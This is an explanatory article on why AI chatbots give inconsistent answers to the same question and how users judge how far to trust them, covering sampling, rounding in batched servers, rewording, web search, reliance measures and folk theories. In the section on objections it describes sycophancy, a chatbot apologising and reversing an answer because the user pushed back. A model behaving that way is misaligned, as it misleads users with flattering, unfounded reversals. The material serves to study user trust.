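# How users interpret inconsistent AI answers and judge how far to trust a system they cannot inspect

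## What does it mean to trust an AI system to the right degree?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT often answer the same question differently when asked again, and users must decide how far to trust a system whose workings they cannot see. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo, and it says yes. A day later they ask again in the same words, and it says no. The first answer is right (Paris has hosted three times and Tokyo twice), but both are equally fluent, and nothing on the screen shows which to believe.

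In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 16 people to answer a set of questions, including the Olympics question, with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One participant saw ChatGPT answer simple questions inconsistently and concluded, "I don't trust it as much." That seems reasonable, since one of two contradictory answers to a yes-or-no question must be wrong. But it leaves open how much less to trust the system, and on which questions.

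A chatbot runs on a language model, which computes a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next in a text. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This randomness is one reason repeated answers differ. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. The user sees only what they typed and the replies, not the weights, the computation or the training text. They usually can't see the instructions that the company places before the conversation either, and they may not know which version of the model is answering. These hidden parts are the system's internals. Some companies publish their models' weights, but an ordinary user cannot interpret them.

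### Trust, reliance and calibration

The usual definition of trust in this field comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which defines it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. This attitude is distinct from reliance, which is what the person does with the output, whether they copy it, act on it or discard it. Lee and See connect the two with a model from social psychology in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

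Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's reliability on the task at hand. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do. Lee and See called the opposite error "distrust", but Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, prefer "undertrust" for chatbots because it emphasises the opportunities that overcautious users miss. The corresponding terms for behaviour are overreliance, which means following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance, which means rejecting it when it is right.

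The idea of calibrated trust came out of research on industrial automation. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, credit it to a 1987 paper by Muir. Muir and Moray later reported two experiments on a simulated process-control task in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996). Operators used the automation they trusted and preferred to do the work by hand when they distrusted it. Any sign of incompetence lowered their trust, even a fault that didn't affect overall performance. Distrust of one function also spread to another function of the same component, but not to separate components. A chatbot user who catches one contradiction and starts to doubt everything else would fit this pattern. The pattern is in some doubt, however, because FORRT's catalogue of replication attempts lists only one for *Trust in automation. Part II*, and that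 2021 attempt did not reproduce the reported results.

Lee and See opened their 2004 review with well-known cases of people trusting automation too much or too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. By contrast, some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

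Lee and See also saw that it is not enough for trust to match a system's capability on average. Trust has good *resolution* if it changes noticeably when the system's capability changes, and high *specificity* if users trust particular functions at particular moments rather than the system as a whole. Specificity probably matters more for chatbots than it did for autopilots, which do only a few jobs. Users ask chatbots about law, arithmetic and cooking, and there is no reason to expect the same error rate on each.

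Some users try to be specific about how far they trust an AI system. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland. One respondent would never trust ChatGPT on important, complex questions outside their own knowledge but relied on it heavily for everyday questions and purchases. Another reported trusting the information 100% "if it's ok to be wrong", and 70 to 80% if it had to be correct. The second reply confuses how likely an answer is to be right with how sure a person needs to be before acting on it. Only the latter depends on the stakes, so when more is at stake, a calibrated user would keep the same estimate of the system's accuracy but need to be surer before relying on it.

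### Why researchers measure trust and reliance separately

People can rely on an AI system they distrust, so a questionnaire about trust is not enough to establish how much they rely on it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science and found some who distrusted AI but used it anyway. One called it "terrible at math" but said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Another knew that it made mistakes but could check them in private without being judged, and so used it "way more than I probably should". The students trusted teaching assistants but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. Eight people's accounts of their own habits can show that reliance despite distrust exists, but not how common it is. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), an earlier review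 of the field, discusses it as "reliance without trust", meaning reliance with little or no trust.

Larger samples show a similar pattern. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own inclination to rely on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendation (r = .425). The ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they did so.

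Even an accurate report of trust would not show whether the trust was deserved. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a person may rate a system highly simply because it tends to agree with them. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, a review of 96 studies, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) excluded experiments that only compared trust with and without an explanation. Whether a rise in trust is good or bad depends on how capable the system is, and those experiments did not measure capability.

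### Measuring reliance

The standard measurement compares a person's final answers with the system's, separately for questions the system gets right and questions it gets wrong. The overreliance rate is the share of the system's wrong answers that the person accepts, and the underreliance rate is the share of its right answers that the person rejects.

A single agreement rate hides both. For example, two hypothetical users, Ana and Ben, each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions with help from a chatbot that is right on 70 and wrong on 30.

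| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the chatbot when it is right (70 questions) | 65 | 49 |
| Agrees with the chatbot when it is wrong (30 questions) | 5 | 21 |
| Agrees with the chatbot in total | 70 | 70 |
| Final answers that are correct | 90 | 58 |

Ana and Ben both follow the chatbot 70% of the time, which is also how often it is right. Ana overrelies on it by following 17% of its wrong answers and underrelies on it by rejecting 7% of its right ones. Ben follows right and wrong answers at the same rate, and would have scored 12 points higher by copying every answer. He would count as well calibrated under a loose definition, because his rate of agreement matches the chatbot's accuracy, but he lacks discrimination, the ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

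Researchers often measure discrimination with d′, which comes from signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people pick out a signal from noise. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) count following correct advice as a hit and following incorrect advice as a false alarm. d′ is then z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Ben's d′ is zero and Ana's is about 2.4. Response bias is a separate measure of how readily a person accepts advice, whatever its quality.

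Published results can look different once researchers analyze right and wrong advice separately. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. This gain is not evidence that participants had become better at telling right advice from wrong, because the effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between the two.

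Measuring only one of overreliance and underreliance also causes problems. A test that counts only caught errors would give full marks to someone who rejects everything a chatbot produces, since that person never overrelies. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) makes this objection and proposes placing true but surprising statements beside the errors and deducting marks for changing them. The 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review lean towards the one-sided count, with 13 reporting overreliance and only 8 reporting underreliance.

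There is a further gap in the table. Nothing in it shows that Ana got any help from the chatbot. She may have known 90 of the answers beforehand and never looked at it. For this reason 20 of the 22 experiments had people answer first, then showed them the system's answer and let them revise. Only disagreements are informative in this design, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four ways in which they can end:

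- The person starts out wrong, the advice is right, and the person switches (correct AI reliance) or stays put (incorrect self-reliance).
- The person starts out right, the advice is wrong, and the person stays put (correct self-reliance) or switches (overreliance).

Two ratios summarise the results. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they should, and *relative self-reliance* is how often they keep their own answer when they should.

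Berger and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfakes and judging news headlines. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they switched to its answer in only 34% of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 80%. People mostly stayed with their initial answer, so the 80% is not in itself evidence of good judgment. The AI was right in about three of every five disagreements, while people's final answers were, by these figures, right in about half, so they would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer. However, most of these systems were specialised decision aids, and chatbot users seldom commit to an answer before asking, so this reluctance to switch may not carry over to them.

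Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the standard count of reliance errors confuses two faults. A person can follow the system too often or too rarely overall, or follow it about as often as they should but on the wrong occasions. This confusion produces a paradox in the literature. People working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow it too little, yet by the standard count, most of their losses come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they follow it too much.

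They address this by defining reliance as the probability that a person takes the AI's answer when it differs from their own, and comparing the person with an ideal reasoner who has the same information. If the person does worse than the ideal reasoner, part of the gap comes from following the AI too often or too rarely (*reliance loss*), and the rest comes from choosing the wrong occasions to follow it (*discrimination loss*). The ideal reasoner also follows some wrong answers, when they looked likely to be right on the information available. The standard count would include these as overreliance.

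All of these measures suit questions with a known answer and a single piece of advice, but much chatbot use is different. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that people rephrase their questions, refine the output and combine pieces of several replies, so they may not accept or reject anything at a single moment. Records of real conversations do not solve this problem, because they show what users type next but mostly not what they believe or later decide, a limit that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) acknowledges. The participants were also a narrow group, with laypeople or crowd workers in 20 of the 22 experiments, often doing tasks in which they had no stake. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among their 96.

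### Mental models and folk theories

How a user interprets two conflicting answers depends partly on their mental model of the system, the working idea of how it operates that they use to predict what it will do. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up stored facts may take a switch from yes to no as a sign that somebody changed the record, or that the system is broken. Someone who thinks it composes likely text will expect some variation, and might ask a third time to see which answer comes up more often. An incomplete mental model can still be useful, but to calibrate their trust, users need one that predicts roughly where the system will make errors.

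A folk theory is an informal, not necessarily false, explanation of a technology that users build from experience and what they hear from others. For example, a user might believe that a chatbot answers better when people are polite to it, or that the company has quietly weakened it to save money. Folk theories spread from person to person, and one person's mental model may contain several.

Lee and See held that people can base their trust on how well a machine performs, how it works and what its designers built it for, and that they infer one of these from another. Users of a closed system such as a chatbot can hardly avoid doing this, because they see only some of its performance and have to infer most of the rest.

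## Why does the same AI system give different answers, and what does a change show?

An AI system may change its answer because its software picked different words at random, the servers were busier, the question or the text around it was different, a web search returned other pages, or the company replaced the model. These changes look alike on the screen but mean different things. If random word choice alone turned a yes into a no, the model assigned a substantial probability to both, and the user has little reason to trust either. If a web search found a newer article, the second answer may be better informed.

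### Random word choice

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain sampling with an invented customer-service system that must choose its first step on a refund request. The model gives each option a score: 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for passing the case to a person, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for refusing. Software then converts each score z into a probability by dividing e^(z/T) by the sum of e^(z/T) over all the options, where T is the temperature, a setting that developers choose. At a temperature of 1, the four probabilities are 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. The software uses a random number to choose an option according to these probabilities, so the system looks up the order in roughly two runs out of three. The probability of looking up the order rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 45% at a temperature of 2.

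A language model scores tens or hundreds of thousands of candidate tokens each time it chooses the next one. Each choice affects the ones after it, so a small early difference can grow. If a chatbot writes out its reasoning first, it may make hundreds of these choices before it answers yes or no, and two runs can diverge at any of them.

The randomness is deliberate, because text made only of the most probable words tends to become repetitive. But a single answer doesn't show how likely the other answers were. If a chatbot has a 70% chance of answering yes to the question about Paris, Tokyo and the Olympics, about three in ten users will get a no, without seeing that a yes was more likely.

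### Variation at the most deterministic setting

Developers can turn sampling off by setting the temperature to zero, which by convention makes the software pick the most probable word every time (*greedy decoding*). The same question should then always get the same answer, but sometimes it doesn't.

The same AI system can give different answers because of rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits of the sum. In the standard 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A model uses many such sums to calculate a score for each possible next word. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and *LLM-42* (2026) describes how processors vary the order of addition to suit the batch's size. The last digits of a user's scores can therefore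 depend on how many other people are using the service. This usually has no visible effect. But *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when the two leading words are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can put the other word first, and the rest of the reply then builds on that word.

In September 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab argued that answers vary because "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies", as quoted by the programmer Willison (2025). It said that the older explanation, that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, was not the main cause. The lab also released code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), the software that companies use to run models has begun to include it.

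The effect on correctness is small. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran four models twice with greedy decoding on 902 school mathematics problems, each in several wordings. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The changes went about equally in both directions, so the models' overall scores barely moved.

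### Changed wording

People seldom repeat a question word for word, and a model computes its probabilities from the exact words, so two questions with the same meaning can get different answers. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of 13 models, found that rewording the questions typically changed a model's overall accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points. Yet for up to 23% of questions, the usual result across the rewordings differed from the result on the original wording. Because gains on some questions mostly offset losses on others, average accuracy can stay nearly the same even when rewording changes the result on the one question a user asks.

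That study used greedy decoding and did not compare rewording a question with asking it again. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih and colleagues made this comparison by giving four models questions from three tests: SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Each question had seven equivalent wordings, and each model answered every wording five times at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, two answers to different wordings were more likely to differ in correctness than two answers to the same wording. For example, when Qwen-3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, answered TruthfulQA questions, two answers differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. The exception was a model that got only about 1%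 of the SimpleQA questions right, which left little room for differences in correctness.

The comparison depends on the wordings being equivalent. A language model wrote them, other models checked them, and human annotators agreed with the checks on 97 to 98% of the pairs they examined. The remaining 2 to 3% might explain some of the smaller differences, but probably not a gap of ten points. All four models are well behind the best current ones, so the percentages may not apply to them.

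Faghih and colleagues call the share of equivalent wordings that a model answers correctly the *accessibility* of a question, A. They derive two measures from it:

- *Access@5* is the chance that at least one of five randomly chosen wordings gets a right answer. It is the average of 1 − (1 − A)⁵ over all questions.
- *Reliable@5* is the chance that all five get a right answer. It is the average of A⁵ over all questions.

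Two hypothetical models each answer half of all requests correctly. The first is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest, however the user words them, so its Access@5 and Reliable@5 are both 50%. The second has an even chance of being right on every wording of every question, so its Access@5 is 97% and its Reliable@5 is 3%. The second model is better for someone who can recognise a right answer, such as a programmer who can run the code. Someone who has to trust the first answer they get can expect the same accuracy from both, but only the first model would give them the same result after a rewording.

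Real models differ less, but the pattern is common. The two measures gave opposite rankings for 53% of 118 pairs of models with nearly equal average accessibility. Trying five different wordings once each, rather than repeating one wording five times, raised Access@5 by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered Reliable@5 by 0.5 to 11.3 points. So a user who only presses "regenerate" will tend to think a chatbot is more consistent than it is.

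### Earlier conversation, stored memory and objections

Besides the user's question and the company's instructions, the model may receive the conversation so far, notes the system saved from earlier conversations, and documents the system retrieved. A change in any of these can change the probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal point out that in such cases nobody has really repeated the question, even though the typed words are identical. If a chatbot has stored a note that one user is a nurse, it may answer a question about drug doses differently for that user than for a friend who types the same words.

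Repeating a question in the same conversation is also sometimes useless as a check, because the system generates its second answer from text that includes the first. If the two answers agree, the second may be little more than a copy of the first.

An objection works the same way. If the user types "Are you sure? I thought it was Tokyo", those words enter the text too, and an apology with a revised answer is a likely continuation. Training can strengthen this tendency, which researchers call sycophancy, if it rewards replies that people like. A reversal therefore shows that the objection had an effect, but it is poor evidence that the first answer was a guess or that the second is right. A better check is to ask again in a new conversation, with memory off and no hint of the preferred answer. The user could also object to an answer they know is correct. If the chatbot reverses that answer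 too, its reversals are weak evidence about which answers are right.

### Web search

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. Pages change, and two searches may return different ones. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) measured how much answers vary in such systems. In July 2026, the researchers sent 200 questions to the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked each site every question 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States, and collected 60,000 responses. All the questions called for a list, such as products or warning signs. Two responses from the same service to the same question had different first items 32% of the time.

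Search results explained surprisingly little of this variation. Pairs of ChatGPT answers that used the same search query and cited the same sites scored only 0.82 on a measure of how well two ranked lists agree, where 1 means full agreement, compared with an average of 0.73 for all pairs of ChatGPT answers. The researchers could observe only part of what each service retrieved, so they could not separate the effect of search from the effects of sampling, routing requests to different models, or experiments the companies were running.

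A different first item is often harmless, since many of the questions were matters of taste and several answers could be good. Lists were steadier for objective questions. But one service could give the same answer every time while another consistently gave a different one, so repeating a question in a single service may not reveal the disagreement. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala, a buffalo race, first every time. Perplexity never listed it and named the same three other sports every time.

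Systems that act for the user, such as by browsing or running code, can vary for more reasons. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a system can behave differently from run to run even with sampling off, because its surroundings change, partly through its own actions.

### A changed model version

Companies have replaced the model behind a product without changing the product's name, and outsiders cannot easily tell such a replacement from ordinary variation. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports a test with 30 engineering problems that contained a flaw and had no valid solution. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them in three early runs, but only 12 in a later run. Two other Claude models hardly changed between their earlier and later runs, which makes a fault in the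 test less likely. Even so, the researchers could not tell whether the company had altered the model or whether three runs had been too few to show how much it varies. Ordinary users who feel that a chatbot has got worse usually lack the fixed set of problems and earlier scores that the researchers had for comparison.

A new version can also be better on average but worse on a particular user's questions. When Faghih and colleagues moved from smaller to larger models in the same family, accessibility on school mathematics rose for 24% of questions and fell for 5%. They also switched on a mode in which Alibaba's Qwen3 models reason at length before answering. On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, this lowered average accuracy by only 3 points, but accessibility rose for 25% of questions and fell for 32%.

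### How often do answers change when the question stays the same?

The best-known measurement comes from Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*. They had ChatGPT judge whether 719 hypotheses from marketing and management journals were true or false, asking about each one ten times with an identical prompt. They ran the test in 2024 with GPT-3.5 and again in 2025 with GPT-5 mini. They counted an answer as right if it matched the paper's finding.

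| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Some right, some wrong | 19.8% | 13.2% |
| Average accuracy | 76.5% | 80% |

Publicity about this study stressed the changing answers. In Washington State University's *AI gets a D*, Cicek recalls "several cases where there were five true, five false". ChatGPT gave the same answer all ten times in 86.8% of cases. SciTechDaily reported that it was consistent in only about 73%, but that figure is the share it got right all ten times, so it leaves out the hypotheses it always got wrong. By 2025, slightly more hypotheses had ten wrong answers than had a mixture of right and wrong ones. ChatGPT tended strongly to answer "true". It was right on only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the original studies had not supported, so it probably made many of its constant errors by calling such hypotheses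 true.

Results for newer models range from almost no variation to a great deal, partly because researchers measure different things. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*, Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 the same 993 questions five times. (Scrum is a method for organising teamwork, mostly in software.) With the same instructions, a model's best and worst scores differed by only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points. Total scores reveal little about consistency on single questions, because a model can get different questions wrong in each run and still have the same total.

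Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, compared repeated answers to the same question. Three models predicted how each of 340 Americans had answered two survey questions about vaccines, ten times each at a low temperature of 0.2. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 to 0.98, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other. Consistent predictions could still be wrong. Claude predicted that 34% of the respondents would disagree that vaccines are safe, when only 4% had.

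Longer answers are harder to compare. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports an experiment that asked each model the same 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu 30 times and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, from 0 to 1. GPT-5 averaged 0.932 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.968. Such scores can miss a contradiction, because two paragraphs that differ only in the word "not" may still score high.

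Answers vary much more when the questions are near the limit of what a model can do. In *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 made 20 attempts at each of 100 questions. Only 15% of the attempts succeeded, but it solved 44 of the questions at least once. It averaged about seven successes in 20 attempts on those 44, so a user who asked one of them once would probably not have got the right answer.

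Some systems repeat the same answers, including wrong ones. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) covers several models built to choose between options rather than to converse. One of them, Luna Decisions, picked the same option in all three runs on every question it answered. It was right 89% of the time, so it repeated the same wrong choice on roughly one question in nine.

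### What repetition can prove

Suppose someone puts yes-or-no questions to a system, and the questions fall into three groups. On 70% of them the system knows the answer, in the sense that it is right 95% of the time. On 20% it is guessing and is right half the time. On the remaining 10% it is mistaken and is right only 5% of the time, perhaps because its training text repeated a popular error. The user cannot see which group a question belongs to. The chance that a single answer is right is

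0.70 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.77.

Suppose the user now asks the same question again in a new conversation. Two answers to a yes-or-no question agree if both are right or both are wrong. The chance that both are right is 0.70 × 0.95² + 0.20 × 0.50² + 0.10 × 0.05² = 0.682, and the chance that both are wrong, calculated the same way, is 0.142. The answers therefore agree on 82.4% of questions, and when they agree, they are right 0.682 / 0.824 = 83% of the time. When they disagree, exactly one is right, and each has a 50% chance of being that one.

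| What the user has seen | Chance that a given answer is right | System knows | System is guessing | System is mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 77% | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Two answers that agree | 83% | 77% | 12% | 11% |
| Five answers that agree | 87% | 86% | 2% | 12% |
| Two answers that disagree | 50% | 38% | 57% | 5% |

The last three columns give the chance that the question belongs to each group. Five agreeing answers nearly rule out guessing, because a system that picks randomly between two answers rarely picks the same one five times. They do nothing to rule out a mistake, because a system with a wrong answer repeats it as consistently as a system with the right one. The chance of a mistake rises from 10% to 12% because guessing becomes less likely. The chance that the answers are right cannot exceed 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.10) = 87.5%, however many agreeing answers the user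 collects.

A disagreement is more informative than an agreement here, because it lowers the chance that the first answer is right by 27 points, while an agreement raises it by only 6. After a disagreement, a user might ask a third time and go with the majority. In this example the majority is then right 65% of the time, which is less often than a single answer to a randomly chosen question.

The percentages are invented, and the ceiling depends on them. The ceiling is the share of questions the system knows the answer to, divided by the share on which it either knows the answer or is mistaken. On a topic where it is mistaken as often as it knows, agreement does not show whether the answer is right. The calculation also assumes that the answers are independent attempts at the same question, but a second answer from the same conversation is not independent of the first. Rewording the question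 each time is a stricter test, because it can also expose answers that depend on a particular phrasing.

The 2025 results of Cicek and colleagues are very close to this example. ChatGPT was right on 80% of single answers. It gave the same answer all ten times for 86.8% of hypotheses, and it was right on 84% of those, so nine further matching answers raised the chance of being right by about 4 points. On the hypotheses where its answers varied, it was right a little over half the time, which is close to guessing. About 70% of its wrong answers were on hypotheses it got wrong every time, so asking again would not have exposed them.

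### Methods that use agreement between answers

Developers have turned this signal into automatic checks. *Self-consistency* methods sample several answers to one question and measure how far they agree. One version returns the most common answer, which would raise accuracy in the example above from 77% to 80% at most. A majority vote corrects occasional slips on questions the system usually gets right, but it leaves accuracy at 50% on guesses and makes errors more likely on questions the system usually gets wrong. Another version, SelfCheckGPT, uses disagreement as a warning that the system may have made something up.

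Counting agreement is easy for yes-or-no answers and harder for sentences, because "Paris" and "It was Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. *Semantic entropy*, a method Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, first groups the sampled answers by meaning, putting two answers in the same group if each implies the other. It then computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers all mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If nine agree and one differs, it is 0.47, and if they split five to five, it is 1. High entropy suggests that the system is guessing. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) summarises both semantic entropy and consistency checks such as SelfCheckGPT, and notes that consistency checks miss errors that a model repeats reliably.

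Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats. They collected wrong answers from four models, sampled 15 more answers to each question, and called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. Their score for semantic entropy was the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. Scores could fall below 0.5 because variation counts as a sign of error, and right answers sometimes varied a little while self-consistent errors, by definition, never did.

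Tan and colleagues compared nine models with between 1 and 72 billion weights. Errors that varied from answer to answer were much rarer in the larger models, but self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. If this also holds for today's much stronger models, asking again will fail to reveal a growing share of the remaining errors. However, the nine models date from 2024, and the study did not establish what causes self-consistent errors.

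Asking a second model may reveal errors that repeating the question to the first would miss. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from another company, repeated an error. Asking a different chatbot would therefore often be more useful than asking the same one again. But models learn from much of the same public text and can share its errors. Vilar and colleagues tested three models on the statement that in Scrum the "product owner" is the main person responsible for engaging stakeholders. The official guide gives this task to the whole team, but blogs and training courses have for years given it to the product owner. All three models called the statement true, even when the prompt told them to base their answers on the guide.

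## How do people explain answers that change?

Users cannot see why an answer changed, so they explain it using what they know about search engines, other people and companies. Some think the system looked the question up again and found something else. Others blame their own wording, put the change down to chance, say the system got confused, or suspect the company of steering the answer. Their explanation affects what they do next. Someone who thinks the system found a new source will believe the later answer, while someone who blames their wording will rephrase the question.

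The evidence is mostly indirect because researchers have usually asked people how a chatbot produces its answers or who is to blame for a bad one, and have rarely asked them why two particular answers differed.

### The system looks things up

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, interviewed 19 ChatGPT users in 2023 for a study of privacy. They sorted 18 of them by their ideas of how ChatGPT produces a reply:

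- Four people treated it as *magic*. A message goes in and a reply comes out, and they could say little about what happens in between.
- Eight people thought of it as a *super searcher* that picks keywords out of the question, looks them up on the internet or in a database, and combines what it finds. One of them assumed that humans helped.
- Six people described a *stochastic parrot*, a single trained model that generates one word after another, partly at random. All six had technical backgrounds.

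Only the stochastic parrot model would lead a user to expect different answers to the same question. Users who picture a super searcher would expect the same answer unless the sources change, and those who picture magic would have no expectation either way. But the parrot model can mislead too. Lin (2026) says in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the phrase began as shorthand for a broad critique of language models and became a folk theory when people used it as a complete account of them. Experts can also hold folk theories, because "folk" refers to the kind of explanation.

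The super searcher idea is also common among the general public. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an analysis of the survey data on Punya Mishra's website, reports what respondents thought an AI system does when it responds to a prompt.

| What the AI is doing | Share of respondents |
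|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing which words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a human in the background writes | 6% |

Two thirds of the respondents chose a database or a script, either of which would keep giving the same answer unless the stored text changed. Regular users did no better than the rest, with 44% choosing the database and 27% the right answer. Experience with chatbots doesn't seem to correct the idea, although a single survey can't show how anyone's views change over time. Respondents also had to choose one option, and those who knew that many chatbots now search the web before answering may have picked the database as the closest match.

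*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) used focus groups to study where laypeople's theories of chatbots come from. Participants formed their theories by interpreting terms they had heard, such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own chats, and comparing chatbots with familiar objects. The theories covered where a chatbot gets its knowledge, what it is like and what people can expect of it, and they shaped how participants used chatbots.

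### What Copilot users expect when they ask again

Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on the search-engine idea in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*. They recruited 20 people at King's College London who had used other chatbots or voice assistants but not Copilot, the Microsoft assistant built into the Edge browser. Seventeen were women, and the average age was 25. Participants thought aloud while using Copilot to look up the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient, and to plan a weekend city visit with a museum and a restaurant. After each task, the interviewers asked why Copilot had included this information and what it might have returned instead, but they did not answer questions about how Copilot worked.

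Participants most often described Copilot as a search engine that summarises its results. This is close to the truth, since Copilot does give its language model the results of a Bing search. The interface also encourages this idea by displaying messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho" while the user waits. But the description leaves out that the model picks its words partly at random, so it can produce different summaries from identical search results.

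Most participants also thought Copilot chose its results by popularity, but they meant different things by it. Some thought it used the top search results or the pages with the most clicks, and others thought it repeated what most sources said. One believed it had taught itself from earlier users' ratings of its answers. Someone who thinks Copilot relies on clicks would take a changed answer to mean that a page had become more popular, while someone who thinks it learns from ratings would conclude that other users had disliked the old answer.

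Many participants believed that the same question, asked again later, would get the same answer as long as Copilot's sources on the topic had not changed. Someone who believes this will assume that a changed answer reflects new information. Suppose a user asks on Monday when a museum closes and Copilot answers five, then asks again on Friday and it answers six. The user would conclude that the museum has extended its hours and plan for six. That may be right, but if the model just generated different words on Friday, the later answer is no more reliable than the earlier one.

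The belief is roughly correct for many questions, since ChatGPT never changed its verdict on most of the hypotheses that Cicek and colleagues tested. But it fails when the system is guessing, which is when users most need a warning. It also discourages people from asking twice, so they seldom see the evidence against it.

### "I asked badly"

When Copilot did not return what they wanted, participants often blamed themselves. They felt that a better prompt, such as a more specific or more defensive one, would have worked. Seymour and colleagues connect this self-blame with participants' uncertainty about how to phrase a question. Participants felt that a differently worded question would get a different answer, but they did not agree on which wording was best.

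Almost every participant had a strategy for writing prompts, and the strategies conflicted. Some described what they wanted in as much detail as possible, believing that a detailed prompt produces a detailed answer. Others split the task into several short prompts because they thought the system misses details in long ones. Still others wrote as they would to a person. They had learned these methods mostly by trial and error, and some from friends and social media. One had repeatedly looked up ready-made prompts online, such as ones telling ChatGPT to assume it is an expert before reading a paper. Nobody mentioned using guidance from the company that made the system.

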